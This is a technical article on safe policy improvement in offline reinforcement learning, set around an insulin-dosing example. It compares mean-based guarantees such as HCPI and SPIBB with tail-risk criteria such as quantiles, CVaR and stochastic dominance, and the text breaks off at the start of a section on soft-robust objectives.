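# Safe policy improvement with guarantees on the return distribution: dominance, quantile and CVaR tests against the behavior policy

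## Learning from logged data and the guarantee on average return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision earns some reward and also changes the situation in which the next one is made. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner takes no actions itself and must propose a better decision rule using only a fixed log of an existing rule's decisions and their consequences. Safe policy improvement also requires that, with high probability, the new rule be no worse than the old one. In most of the literature, "no worse" means no worse on average. In a smaller body of work, the whole distribution of results, or at least its bad end, must be no worse. This work builds on definitions and tests first developed for the average.

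### Policies, episodes and returns

Suppose a clinic wants to learn insulin dosing from its own records. At each decision point, the patient is in some state (blood glucose, recent meals, time since the last injection) and the clinician takes an action, which is a dose. The patient's next state depends on the current state, the dose and chance. Each step has a reward, which is positive while glucose stays in the healthy range, lower when it rises above that range, and strongly negative when it falls dangerously low.

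A Markov decision process formalizes this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future, which is at best roughly true for real patients.

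A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the process, such as one patient's week, and its return is the total discounted reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. Returns vary between patients treated under the same policy, so each policy has a distribution of returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the mean of this distribution, the expected return J(π). The behavior policy β is the policy that produced the log, here the current practice of the clinic's staff.

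In 2019, Philip Thomas and others used a simulated diabetes task to demonstrate an algorithm that avoids policies leading to dangerously low blood sugar, according to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025).

### How a policy learned from records can be worse

The simplest offline method estimates each transition probability by its frequency in the log, then finds the best policy for the estimated process as though the estimate were the truth. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, ran this method on a small grid with 25 states and four actions per state. It beat the behavior policy on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. They trace the failures to actions that the behavior policy rarely takes. Some state-action pairs appear only once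 or twice in the log, however long it is.

Suppose the clinic's records show an unusually large dose at moderately high glucose only twice, and both patients did well. The estimated risk of a severe low is then zero, but if the true risk were one in five, two good outcomes would still occur 64% of the time. Such errors do not cancel out across the many rare state-action pairs, because the optimizer favors high estimated values and so tends to select pairs whose estimates are too high by chance.

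Methods built on neural networks have the same problem in another form. They learn a Q-function, an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the network trains only on actions in the log, but its training targets use the values of actions that the new policy would choose, some of which never occur in the log. When the network overestimates the value of such an action, the policy shifts toward it, and an offline learner cannot discover the error by trying the action as an online learner would.

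A poor state representation can also make the new policy worse than the old one. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the learner treats two states as one because they have nearly the same value under the old policy. A new action earns +2 in the common state and −2/ε in the rare one, which the process reaches with probability ε. Taking the action in both states earns roughly 2(1−ε) − 2 on average, which is a loss. The clinical counterpart would be two groups of patients who do equally well on present dosing, so that the records provide no training signal for separating them, although only one group tolerates more insulin.

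### The mean-based guarantee

Safe policy improvement, in its standard form, requires the learner to return a policy π such that

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(β) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability in this guarantee is over datasets, not patients. The environment is fixed but unknown, and the log is one random sample from it. If the clinic could collect its records many times and rerun the learner each time, the returned policy's mean return would be more than ζ below the behavior policy's in at most a fraction δ of the reruns. The margin ζ is in units of return, so whether a given ζ makes the guarantee strict or meaningless depends on how much returns vary in the problem.

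A learner can always satisfy the condition by returning β itself. This abstention is legitimate, and every method below relies on some form of it. The methods differ in their assumptions and in how much data they need before they return a different policy.

### Search on one part of the log, test on the other

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, obtain the guarantee on average return from a final test. Their algorithm places a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy, then uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's mean return. If the bound reaches a floor ρ₋, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

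Splitting the data into training and test sets guards against multiple comparisons. A test with error rate δ wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to δ. If the learner tried two policies on the same data and kept whichever passed, the error rate could reach 2δ, and a realistic search tries thousands. Testing only one candidate, on data not used in the search, keeps the error rate at δ. To choose that candidate, the learner uses the training data to predict each policy's lower bound on a test set of the known size, then picks the policy with the best estimated return among those it expects to pass.

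To estimate the mean of a policy that nobody has run, the method multiplies each logged return by an importance weight, the ratio of the probabilities that the candidate and the behavior policy give to the episode's actions. Call the weighted returns X₁ to Xₙ. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's mean, but a few of them can be enormous. The bound therefore caps each at a constant c, giving Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), and takes

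average of Y − s·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)),

where s is the standard deviation of the Yᵢ. Since Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, the Xᵢ are never negative and capping can only pull the average down, which keeps the bound valid. The price shows in the last term. With 720 test episodes, δ = 0.05 and c = 5, it alone subtracts about 0.06.

"High Confidence Policy Improvement" also tests two tighter bounds, one from Student's t-test and one from bootstrap resampling. Both rest on approximations that can fail, so the paper calls algorithms that use them "semi-safe" rather than safe. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the fully valid bound produced an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. An incremental version with the bootstrap bound produced one with as few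 as 50. Wrong acceptances on that task stayed below 0.6% where the setting allowed 5%, so a good part of the data requirement came from the bounds being conservative.

The user supplies the floor ρ₋, which in these experiments was an empirical estimate of the initial policy's mean return. The guarantee therefore compares the candidate with this estimate rather than with the true J(β). If the estimate is below J(β), a policy can pass and still be worse than the one it replaces, by up to the size of the estimation error.

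Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. The original paper bounded the probability of at least one bad acceptance over k rounds by min{1, 2δ}. Thomas (2017) corrected this to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. If a clinic reran the procedure every month at δ = 0.05, the corrected bound would reach 1 after twenty months, leaving no overall guarantee. This bound may be loose, but the erratum left open whether the smaller bound 1 − (1−δ)ᵏ holds, because the rounds share training data and so are not independent.

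### Copy the old policy where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues, builds caution into the policy search instead of testing the final policy. The algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. For pairs with counts below a threshold N∧, the new policy must copy the behavior policy's probability exactly. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm then re-evaluates the resulting policy in the estimated model and repeats until the policy stops changing.

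For example, a glucose state might appear 400 times in the records. Staff gave a low dose in 260 cases, a medium dose in 136 and a high dose in 4, so β is 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. With N∧ = 20, the high dose keeps its probability of 0.01, however good or bad those four outcomes look. The remaining 0.99 all goes to the low or the medium dose, whichever has the higher estimated value under the model. A variant lets the learner reduce the probability of rare actions but never raise it. The proof does not cover this variant, although the variant did better in most of the experiments.

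The proof bounds the shortfall by

ζ = (4Vmax/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − G,

where Vmax is the largest absolute return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. Numbers from the 25-state grid show how little this promises at practical settings. There γ is 0.95 and returns lie between 0 and 1. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05 the first term comes to about 128. A related formula in the same paper gives the number of observations at which plain optimization would be safe to within ζ, and for ζ = 0.1 it asks for some eight million of every pair. The experiments used thresholds between 5 and 20.

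The case for SPIBB at such thresholds is therefore empirical, but fairly strong. Over very many simulated datasets, even the worst 1% of training runs on the grid performed at least as well as the baseline, except for slight failures with low thresholds and logs of only ten episodes. Importance weighting needs no model of the environment and can handle infinitely many states, but the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with episode length. SPIBB handles long horizons better, but it must be able to count visits to each state and copy the behavior policy.

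Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a neural-network method that deliberately underestimates the value of actions unlike those in the log. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy's mean return is no more than ζ below that of the behavior policy as estimated from the log. Here ζ is the sampling error minus the learned policy's gain in the estimated model, so it is calculated rather than set by the user.

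### Mean-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work tries to learn more from the same log. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool observations across state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. For example, if an insulin pump fails equally often whatever the patient's glucose, every record of the pump helps estimate that failure rate. In two test environments, pooling cut the data that SPIBB needed by more than a factor of 100. But one wrong estimate now affects many pairs, and in the worst runs the learned policy fell further below the behavior policy than under ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues observe that every such loss stayed within the permitted ζ, but in their Taxi environment ζ was about 2,895, which is very loose.

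Delgrange and colleagues extend the idea to learned world models, neural networks that predict the next state and reward from raw input such as screen images. They keep the ratio between new and old action probabilities within a narrow range, and show that the gap between predicted and real return then depends on the model's errors on the old policy's data. They give a high-probability version of this theorem in an appendix. Their algorithm matched or beat PPO, a standard method, across 57 Atari games. But it learns online, collecting new data after every update, so it does not solve the clinic's problem.

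Shielding addresses the risk of reaching unsafe states as well as the mean return. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that "safety" in SPIBB means approximate improvement over a baseline assumed to be safe. They use the log to put an interval around each transition probability, compute the worst-case chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, and forbid actions for which that chance is too high. SPIBB then runs on the remaining actions. The user has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On the largest of four benchmarks, a maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk acceptable, which is weaker than capping the risk that the learned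 policy accumulates over a whole episode.

The acceptance test has improved as well. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) shows that any sound test needs at least log(1/δ)/K* episodes in expectation to certify that a candidate beats the behavior policy on average. K* measures how easy it is to tell the true environment from the most similar one in which the candidate brings no improvement. At δ = 0.05 and K* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 episodes. K* is zero when the candidate's advantage depends on actions missing from the log, and then no sound test certifies the candidate with probability above δ, however long the log is. Wang also gives a test whose median stopping time in the main experiments was between 1.13 and 1.64 times the minimum. Older-style bounds needed 9 to 52 times more episodes than that test, or never certified the candidate.

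Abstention can now also be decided for each patient separately. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers one-step treatment decisions and defers to the existing rule for patients on whom near-optimal policies disagree. Other methods still accept or reject a change as a whole. *SNPL* (2025) describes a method that returns the baseline unless some candidate clears corrected lower bounds on several outcomes at once, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to the number of answers a language model drafts before keeping one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends deploying a new policy only if the confidence interval for its value lies above the behavior policy's value, and otherwise gathering more data or keeping the behavior policy.

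### What the average leaves open

All these tests and bounds except the shield concern J. Suppose that under present dosing, 99 patient-weeks in 100 have a return of 70 and one, with a severe low, has a return of −50, for a mean of 68.8. A candidate policy controls glucose more tightly, so that 95 weeks in 100 have a return of 80, but the other five bring deeper lows and a return of −80, for a mean of 72. The candidate still counts as an improvement under the guarantee with ζ = 0, even though severe episodes are five times as frequent and each is worse.

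A heavier penalty on low glucose would reverse the result in this instance, but under any finite penalty, a large enough gain in ordinary weeks can still offset more bad weeks. The worst-case figures in the SPIBB literature do not address this problem, because they average over the worst training runs and score each run by its policy's mean return. They therefore describe performance on unlucky datasets rather than outcomes for unlucky patients. Assessing the risk to patients requires comparing the lower part of the return distribution directly, through CVaR (the average return over the worst episodes) or through dominance at every level of return. Extra records do not help a clinic that tests only the mean, because the candidate's average is in fact higher and a longer log makes the test more certain to accept it.

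## What it can mean for a return distribution to be no worse

The insulin candidate has a higher mean return but more frequent severe weeks, so a criterion that rejects it must depend on more of the return distribution than the mean. Several such criteria exist, and they disagree even in ordinary cases. They are simplest to define if we treat both policies' return distributions as known exactly. Computing confidence bounds on them from logged data is a separate problem.

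Five toy policies show how the criteria differ. The baseline β yields 4 with probability 0.1 and 8 otherwise (mean 7.6). Candidate A yields 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise (mean 9.0). B yields 0 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise (mean 9.5). C yields 6 with probability 0.2 and 9 otherwise (mean 8.4), and D yields 4 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise (mean 9.4). All four candidates pass a mean test.

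### Lower quantiles and CVaR

Write F(x; π) for the CDF of policy π, the probability that its return is at most x. The lower quantile at level α is

q(α; π) = the smallest x with F(x; π) ≥ α.

In finance, this quantile is called value at risk, usually with the sign reversed so that losses are positive. The 10% quantile is the return at which the CDF first reaches 0.1, which is 4 for the baseline and 0 for A. For B it is 10, because B's CDF stays at 0.05 until the return reaches 10.

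CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, or equivalently the average of the quantiles up to α:

CVaR(α; π) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u; π) du.

The worst tenth of B's episodes consists of the 5% that pay 0 and another 5% that pay 10, so its 10% CVaR is 5. A tempting shortcut is to average all returns at or below the quantile. For B that takes in every episode and gives 9.5, which is badly wrong. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several near-definitions of this kind, which agree for continuous distributions but can differ when a single return has positive probability. Their own formula removes the surplus:

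CVaR(α) = (1/α) · ( E[X · 1{X ≤ q}] + q · (α − P(X ≤ q)) ),

where X is the return, q is its lower quantile at α, and 1{X ≤ q} equals 1 when X ≤ q and 0 otherwise. For B this is (9.5 + 10 · (0.1 − 1)) / 0.1 = 5. The correction matters in reinforcement learning, where many tasks pay one of a handful of possible returns.

CVaR never falls as α grows. It is close to the worst possible return when α is tiny and equals the mean at α = 1, so the mean test is a CVaR test at level 1. CVaR is also called Expected Shortfall or tail mean. Many papers measure losses instead of returns and write the level for the worst 5% of outcomes as 95%.

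### First-order dominance

A candidate π dominates β at first order if

F(x; π) ≤ F(x; β) for every x.

For every return x, the candidate is no more likely than the baseline to have a return of x or less. Equivalently, the candidate's α-quantile is at least as high as the baseline's, q(α; π) ≥ q(α; β), at every level α.

D satisfies first-order dominance because its CDF matches the baseline's up to a return of 8 and lies below it from there to 10. If we pair D's 4s with the baseline's 4s and D's 10s with the baseline's 8s, D's return is never lower. Such a pairing exists whenever first-order dominance holds, but it matches episodes by rank, not by patient. A new dosing policy could therefore dominate the old one even if some patients who did well before now do badly, as long as enough others who did badly now do well.

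First-order dominance can also be stated in terms of preferences. A utility function u gives a value to each return, and it is non-decreasing if a higher return is never worth less. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Hadar and Russell's 1969 theorem that π dominates β at first order exactly when E[u(X)] is at least as high under π as under β for every non-decreasing u. The pairing shows that dominance implies this inequality. The converse follows from utilities that equal 1 above a threshold x and 0 otherwise. The expected value of such a utility is 1 − F(x), so if it is at least as high under π for every x, the CDF of π lies at or below that of β everywhere. Setting u(x) = x shows that first-order dominance implies a mean at least as high.

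C fails because it has a 20% chance of a return below 7, compared with 10% for the baseline, so someone who cares only about reaching 7 should keep the baseline.

### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance compares expected shortfalls below a target. For a target η, let S(η; π) = E[max(η − X, 0)], the average amount by which the return misses η, counting zero when it does not. The candidate dominates at second order if

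S(η; π) ≤ S(η; β) for every η.

*Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives this form and an equivalent one in which S(η) is the area under the CDF to the left of η. The area form shows that first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, since a CDF that is never above another has no more area under it to the left of any η.

There is a third form, which is the reason CVaR keeps turning up in this subject: CVaR(α; π) ≥ CVaR(α; β) at every level α. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, derive it from two formulas that turn shortfalls into CVaR and back:

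CVaR(α) = max over η of [ η − S(η)/α ]

S(η) = max over α of [ α · (η − CVaR(α)) ], or 0 if that is negative.

If the candidate's shortfall is no larger at every η, then the first bracket is no smaller at every η, so its maximum is no smaller either. The converse follows from the second formula in the same way.

C satisfies all of this. Up to the 10% level, its CVaR is 6 and the baseline's is 4. At 20% both are 6, because the baseline's worst fifth is half 4s and half 8s. Above 20%, C's CVaR is 9 − 0.6/α, which is higher than the baseline's 8 − 0.4/α.

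The matching class of utilities is the non-decreasing concave functions, which describe risk-averse preferences because an extra unit of return is worth no more at high returns than at low ones. Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) use these utilities to define second-order dominance in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*. They also recall a classical result that gives perhaps the best intuition: π dominates β at second order exactly when adding noise to π's returns can reproduce β's distribution, where the noise averages zero or less at every value of π's return. For example, C's distribution becomes the baseline's if each 6 is replaced by a fair coin flip between 4 and 8, and each 9 is cut to 8. No risk-averse person would welcome either change. Their own theorem weakens the requirement so that, for every x, the noise need only average zero or less over the episodes in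 which π's return is at most x.

### The five policies compared

| Policy | Returns (probability) | Mean | 10% quantile | 10% CVaR | 5% CVaR | Dominates the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 (0.1), 8 (0.9) | 7.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| A | 0 (0.1), 10 (0.9) | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 0 (0.05), 10 (0.95) | 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | No |
| C | 6 (0.2), 9 (0.8) | 8.4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | At second order only |
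| D | 4 (0.1), 10 (0.9) | 9.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | At first and second order |

Except for B at 10%, the CVaR entries need no averaging, because all episodes in the worst 5% or 10% have the same return. A passes the mean test but fails every tail test shown. B passes both tests at 10%, but its worst 5% of episodes have a return of 0, compared with 4 for the baseline. Its CVaR is below the baseline's at every level under about 8.3%.

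First-order dominance over the baseline implies second-order dominance, which implies a mean at least as high. Neither converse holds, because C has second-order but not first-order dominance, and A has a mean at least as high without second-order dominance. First-order dominance also guarantees that every quantile is at least as high as the baseline's, which Ogryczak and Ruszczyński point out is not true of second-order dominance. For example, C's 15% quantile is 6, while the baseline's is 8.

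Passing the quantile test at a given level doesn't imply passing the CVaR test at that level, or vice versa. At 8%, B passes the quantile test (10 against 4) but fails the CVaR test (3.75 against 4). At 15%, C passes the CVaR test but fails the quantile test. Even passing both tests at a single level below 1 doesn't guarantee that the mean is no worse. A policy that always returns 5 beats the baseline on both tests at 10%, but its mean return is 2.6 lower, so a learner that tests one tail level should also test the mean.

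### Risk measures as weighted averages of quantiles

The mean, CVaR and the quantile all have the form

M(π) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u; π) du,

where the weights φ(u) are never negative and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α on levels up to α and zero above gives CVaR, and concentrating all the weight at the level α gives the quantile.

If the weights never increase with u, so that worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones, M is a spectral risk measure. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced this family and proved that its members are coherent and that no other measures of this form are. A coherent measure satisfies four axioms, one of which is that the risk of two combined financial positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The quantile is not coherent because it puts all its weight at α and none on the worse outcomes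 below.

Distortion risk measures allow any non-negative weighting, increasing or not, and so include the quantile. Wu and colleagues show that π dominates β at first order exactly when every distortion measure is at least as high for π. Similarly, π dominates β at second order exactly when every spectral measure is at least as high for π. Acerbi constructs each spectral measure as a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so if every CVaR is at least as high for π, every spectral measure is too.

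A single measure from either family ranks all policies, but the ranking depends on the weights. Scoring each policy by half its mean plus half its 10% CVaR puts B first at 7.25, ahead of C at 7.2 and the baseline at 5.8. Using the 5% CVaR instead lowers B's score to 4.75, below the baseline's. C and D score higher than the baseline under both measures, as dominance guarantees.

Penalizing variance, the older way of allowing for risk, does not have that property. D's variance is 3.24 and the baseline's is 1.44, so the baseline scores higher on mean minus λ times variance once λ exceeds 1, although D is no worse at any rank. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński object to mean-variance models because of this inconsistency with dominance.

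### The case for each criterion

A quantile is easy to explain to a clinician ("at most one week in ten falls below this"), and it exists even when extreme losses make the mean infinite. But it does not depend on how bad the returns below it are. If B's bad return were −30 instead of 0, its mean would be 8.0 and its 10% quantile still 10, so B would pass a joint test of mean and quantile even though its 10% CVaR would be −10. The insulin candidate passes the same test because its 10% quantile rises from 70 to 80, but its CVaR is lower than current practice's at every level below 68%.

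A small change in the level can also make a quantile jump. At 10.1% instead of 10%, A's quantile is 10 and the baseline's is 8, so A passes the quantile test. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR changes continuously with the level. At 10.1%, A still fails the CVaR test by a wide margin.

Banking regulators moved from quantiles to CVaR partly because a quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, recount how the Basel Committee replaced the 99% value at risk with the 97.5% Expected Shortfall, which is CVaR over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. They also show that CVaR at a single level can miss worse losses further into the tail. Converted from losses to returns, their example compares a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.125 to another with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a 1% CVaR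 of about −1.33, but over the worst 0.25% the first averages about −1.39 and the second about −1.55. A test of the mean and the 1% CVaR would therefore allow a switch from the first to the second, despite its larger losses in the extreme tail.

Their remedy is to require a minimum CVaR at each of several levels. On stock index data from 1999 to 2020, adding a second, deeper level changed the measured risk little in most periods but visibly raised it during the dot-com, 2008 and early COVID-19 crises. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles*, a 2024 paper, extends the idea to families of measures other than CVaR. For a learner with a baseline, the natural minimum at each level, such as 10%, 5% and 1%, is the baseline's own CVaR. This requirement would rule out B, but someone still has to choose the levels.

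Dominance removes that choice but can leave distributions unranked. Among A, B, C and D, second-order dominance ranks only two of the six pairs, B over A and D over A. A learner that requires dominance must abstain when the candidate and the baseline are unranked.

Dominance can also depend on episodes too rare to matter. Guan and colleagues note that one normal distribution second-order dominates another exactly when its mean is at least as high and its variance is no greater. Suppose the baseline has mean 70 and standard deviation 10, and a candidate has mean 80 and standard deviation 12. The candidate fails only because its CVaR is lower at levels below about one in a million. First-order dominance is stricter still, since normal CDFs with different variances always cross. Abstaining on such grounds seems hard to defend, and any usable test needs a margin or a limit on how deep into the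 tail it goes.

The choice between the two orders depends on what the return numbers mean. First-order dominance still holds after any increasing rescaling of the return, because it uses only the order of outcomes. Second-order dominance also depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so C beats the baseline only if the step from 4 to 6 is worth at least as much as the step from 6 to 8. That assumption is reasonable for a cautious user when returns are money or hours of healthy glucose, but it is much less clear when an engineer chose the reward numbers to make training work. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) describes risk measures consistent with a family of orders between the two, for users who want some risk aversion without the full concave class.

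### Measuring the size of a violation

Dominance gives only yes or no, which is awkward both for a learning algorithm that needs something to optimize and for a user willing to tolerate a small violation. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, replace it with a number. Their functional for order k is

Ω(π, β) = max over η in [a, b] of [ Fₖ(η; π) − Fₖ(η; β) ],

where F₁ is the CDF and F₂ is the expected shortfall S. If Ω is zero or negative, π dominates β over the interval; if it is positive, it gives the largest violation. With k = 1 it is a difference in probability, and with k = 2 a difference in return.

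On the interval from 0 to 10, the second-order gap against the baseline is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C and D. A reaches its gap at every target η from 4 to 8, where its average shortfall is 0.4 larger than the baseline's. The first-order gaps are 0.1 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D. A and C have the same first-order gap because it measures the maximum difference in probability, regardless of where in the distribution that difference occurs. Yet A's return is 0 a tenth of the time, while C's is never below 6.

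The second-order gap Ω can also be interpreted in terms of utility. Each target η defines a penalty for falling short of it, and Ω is the most by which the candidate's expected penalty can exceed the baseline's under any weighted average of those penalties. Returns cannot be sampled from the candidate offline, but when samples from both policies are available, S is piecewise linear between them, so the difference only needs to be evaluated at the observed returns and the ends of the interval.

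Cen and colleagues restrict η to an interval [a, b] partly because both shortfalls are zero when η is far below all possible returns. A maximum over the whole line can therefore never be negative, so it could not show a clear improvement. But if the interval starts too high, the comparison can miss poor returns in the lower tail. On [8.5, 10], B's second-order gap is −0.475, which suggests clear dominance even though B's worst 5% of episodes return zero.

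Cen and colleagues use Ω to search for a policy that no other policy dominates by more than a small ε. At each step, the algorithm looks for a policy whose gap against the current one is below −ε and switches to it, stopping when it finds none. In a version of the CliffWalking task, where a short path to the goal runs beside a cliff, it learned a policy with nearly the same mean return as a standard method (the means were 0.484 and 0.479) but with consistently lower shortfalls and fewer falls. An undominated policy is not necessarily safe in the sense of safe policy improvement. B has the highest mean of the five, so none of the others dominates it, but it does not dominate the baseline. A safety guarantee requires every comparison to be against β.

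Other functionals add up the violations instead of taking the largest. Wu and colleagues integrate the positive part of the difference between CDFs, which equals the total of the quantile gaps in the wrong direction. This gives 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and C, and 0 for D. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the same integral to the costs of a language model's answers, but they add up the improvements and require the total to reach a threshold. They acknowledge that a positive total does not guarantee dominance. In terms of returns, B's improvements over the baseline total 2.1, so a constraint of this form would accept B for any threshold up to 2.1.

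For safe policy improvement, the most convenient number may be the one that Burzoni and colleagues derive, the largest amount by which the baseline's CVaR exceeds the candidate's at any level. It equals the smallest constant that, added to every return of the candidate, would make it dominate the baseline at second order. It is therefore in the same units as the margin ζ in the mean-based guarantee, which extends directly to

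Pr( CVaR(α; π) ≥ CVaR(α; β) − ζ for every α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

C and D satisfy the inequality inside the brackets with ζ = 0. A and B both need ζ = 4, even though B's zeros are half as frequent as A's, because at very small α the inequality depends only on the worst return.

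## Uncertainty about a policy versus randomness in its outcomes

In a guarantee on CVaR, the percentage 1 − δ refers to the data and the percentage α refers to episodes. A clinic with a short log doesn't know how well a new dosing policy would do on average. More records reduce this data uncertainty, which the literature usually calls epistemic uncertainty. But even a clinic that knew the policy's return distribution exactly couldn't predict which week would bring a severe low. This outcome randomness, usually called aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty, remains however long the log is.

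Uncertainty about a policy and randomness in its outcomes can both be described by a distribution, so the same terms are used for each. A "5% CVaR" may be the average return over the worst 5% of episodes, or the average of the policy's mean returns over the 5% of datasets or possible environments in which it does worst. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that traditional offline methods often conflate the two.

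### Confidence in the mean and the worst 5% of episodes

The insulin candidate described earlier controls glucose tightly and has a mean return of 72, against 68.8 under current practice, but its return is −80 in five weeks out of 100. Assume for simplicity that the clinic could observe 1,000 independent weeks under this policy. A single week's return has a standard deviation of about 35, so the average would have a standard error of about 1.1, and the 95% lower confidence bound on the mean would typically be near 70.2. The clinic could be 95% confident that the mean is higher than under current practice, yet the worst 5% of weeks would still average −80, compared with 46 under current practice. Observing 10,000 weeks would raise the bound to about 71.4 but would not improve the worst weeks.

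Confidence in a better tail doesn't imply equal confidence in a higher mean, either. Suppose a second candidate returns 75 every week if patients absorb insulin at the expected rate, or 60 every week if they absorb it more slowly. Current practice does equally well at either rate, and the log leaves a 20% probability of slow absorption. The clinic can be certain that the candidate has a better tail, because 75 and 60 both exceed current practice's tail value of 46. But it can be only 80% confident of a higher mean, because 60 is less than current practice's mean of 68.8.

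### The percentile criterion

Much of the work on robust offline learning deals only with data uncertainty. It often starts from the Bayesian posterior over environments given the log. Here, unlike in the mean-based guarantee, the dataset is fixed and the environment varies. In both cases, the probability measures how far limited data could mislead the learner.

Write J(π, M) for the mean return of π in environment M. The percentile criterion looks for the policy with the largest y such that

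Pr( J(π, M) ≥ y | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) point out in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this amounts to maximizing the value at risk of J at level δ. The quantile is taken over environments, and within each environment J is a mean over episodes. Laroche and colleagues derive SPIBB from a version with a baseline, which maximizes the posterior average of J(π, M) subject to J(π, M) ≥ J(β, M) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ.

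Optimizing the percentile criterion exactly is NP-hard, so learners usually approximate it. They build an ambiguity set, which contains the true environment with high probability, and maximize the mean return in the worst environment in the set. This approach can be very cautious. In an example from Lobo and colleagues, one action leads to a reward of 0.25 or −1, and the posterior mean probability of −1 is 1/21. With δ = 0.2, the worst environment in a standard ambiguity set has a mean return of 0.025. The percentile criterion gives 0.17 by their calculation, though an exact calculation gives 0.15. Their algorithm takes a quantile of the estimated value over posterior samples at each state, without building an ambiguity set. This gives a tighter lower bound on the criterion.

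The criterion does not account for how returns vary between episodes. In the same example, the guaranteed mean is 0.15, but about one episode in 21 ends at −1, and under the posterior mean probabilities the 5% CVaR over episodes is −0.94.

### Robust baseline regret

An ambiguity set can also make comparison with a baseline needlessly strict. The usual test compares the candidate's mean in its worst environment with the baseline's mean in its best one, although the two policies will face the same environment. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, instead choose π to maximize

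min over M in the ambiguity set of [ J(π, M) − J(β, M) ].

In their illustration, the candidate earns 1 more than the baseline in a state where the data are precise. Both policies then take the same action in a poorly understood state, which yields 10 or −10 depending on the environment. The candidate is therefore better by 1 in either environment. The usual test still rejects it, because it compares the candidate's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10. The same test would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself.

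The best policy under this criterion may have to randomize. In another of their examples, the baseline's mean return is 2 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action a₁ gives 3 and 1, and action a₂ gives 2 and 2, so each improves on the baseline in only one environment. Choosing between them with a fair coin flip raises the mean return by 0.5 over the baseline in both environments.

That hedge works because J is an average. Suppose each action's return is certain once the environment is fixed. In the first environment, the coin flip yields 3 or 2, and its worst 5% of episodes yield 2, the same as the baseline. In the second, it yields 1 or 2, and the worst 5% yield 1, again matching the baseline. Randomizing protects the mean against data uncertainty by adding outcome randomness, and the guaranteed gain in 5% CVaR is zero.

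Minimizing the regret exactly is also NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the baseline's transitions as known. It did best in most of their comparisons on a simulated customer-interaction grid and on energy trading with a battery, though the energy results average only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that when the baseline takes every action with some probability, this approximation treats every transition as known and reduces to simply optimizing the estimated model. They also report that the safety test needed to restore the guarantee always failed in their experiments.

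### Soft-robust objectives

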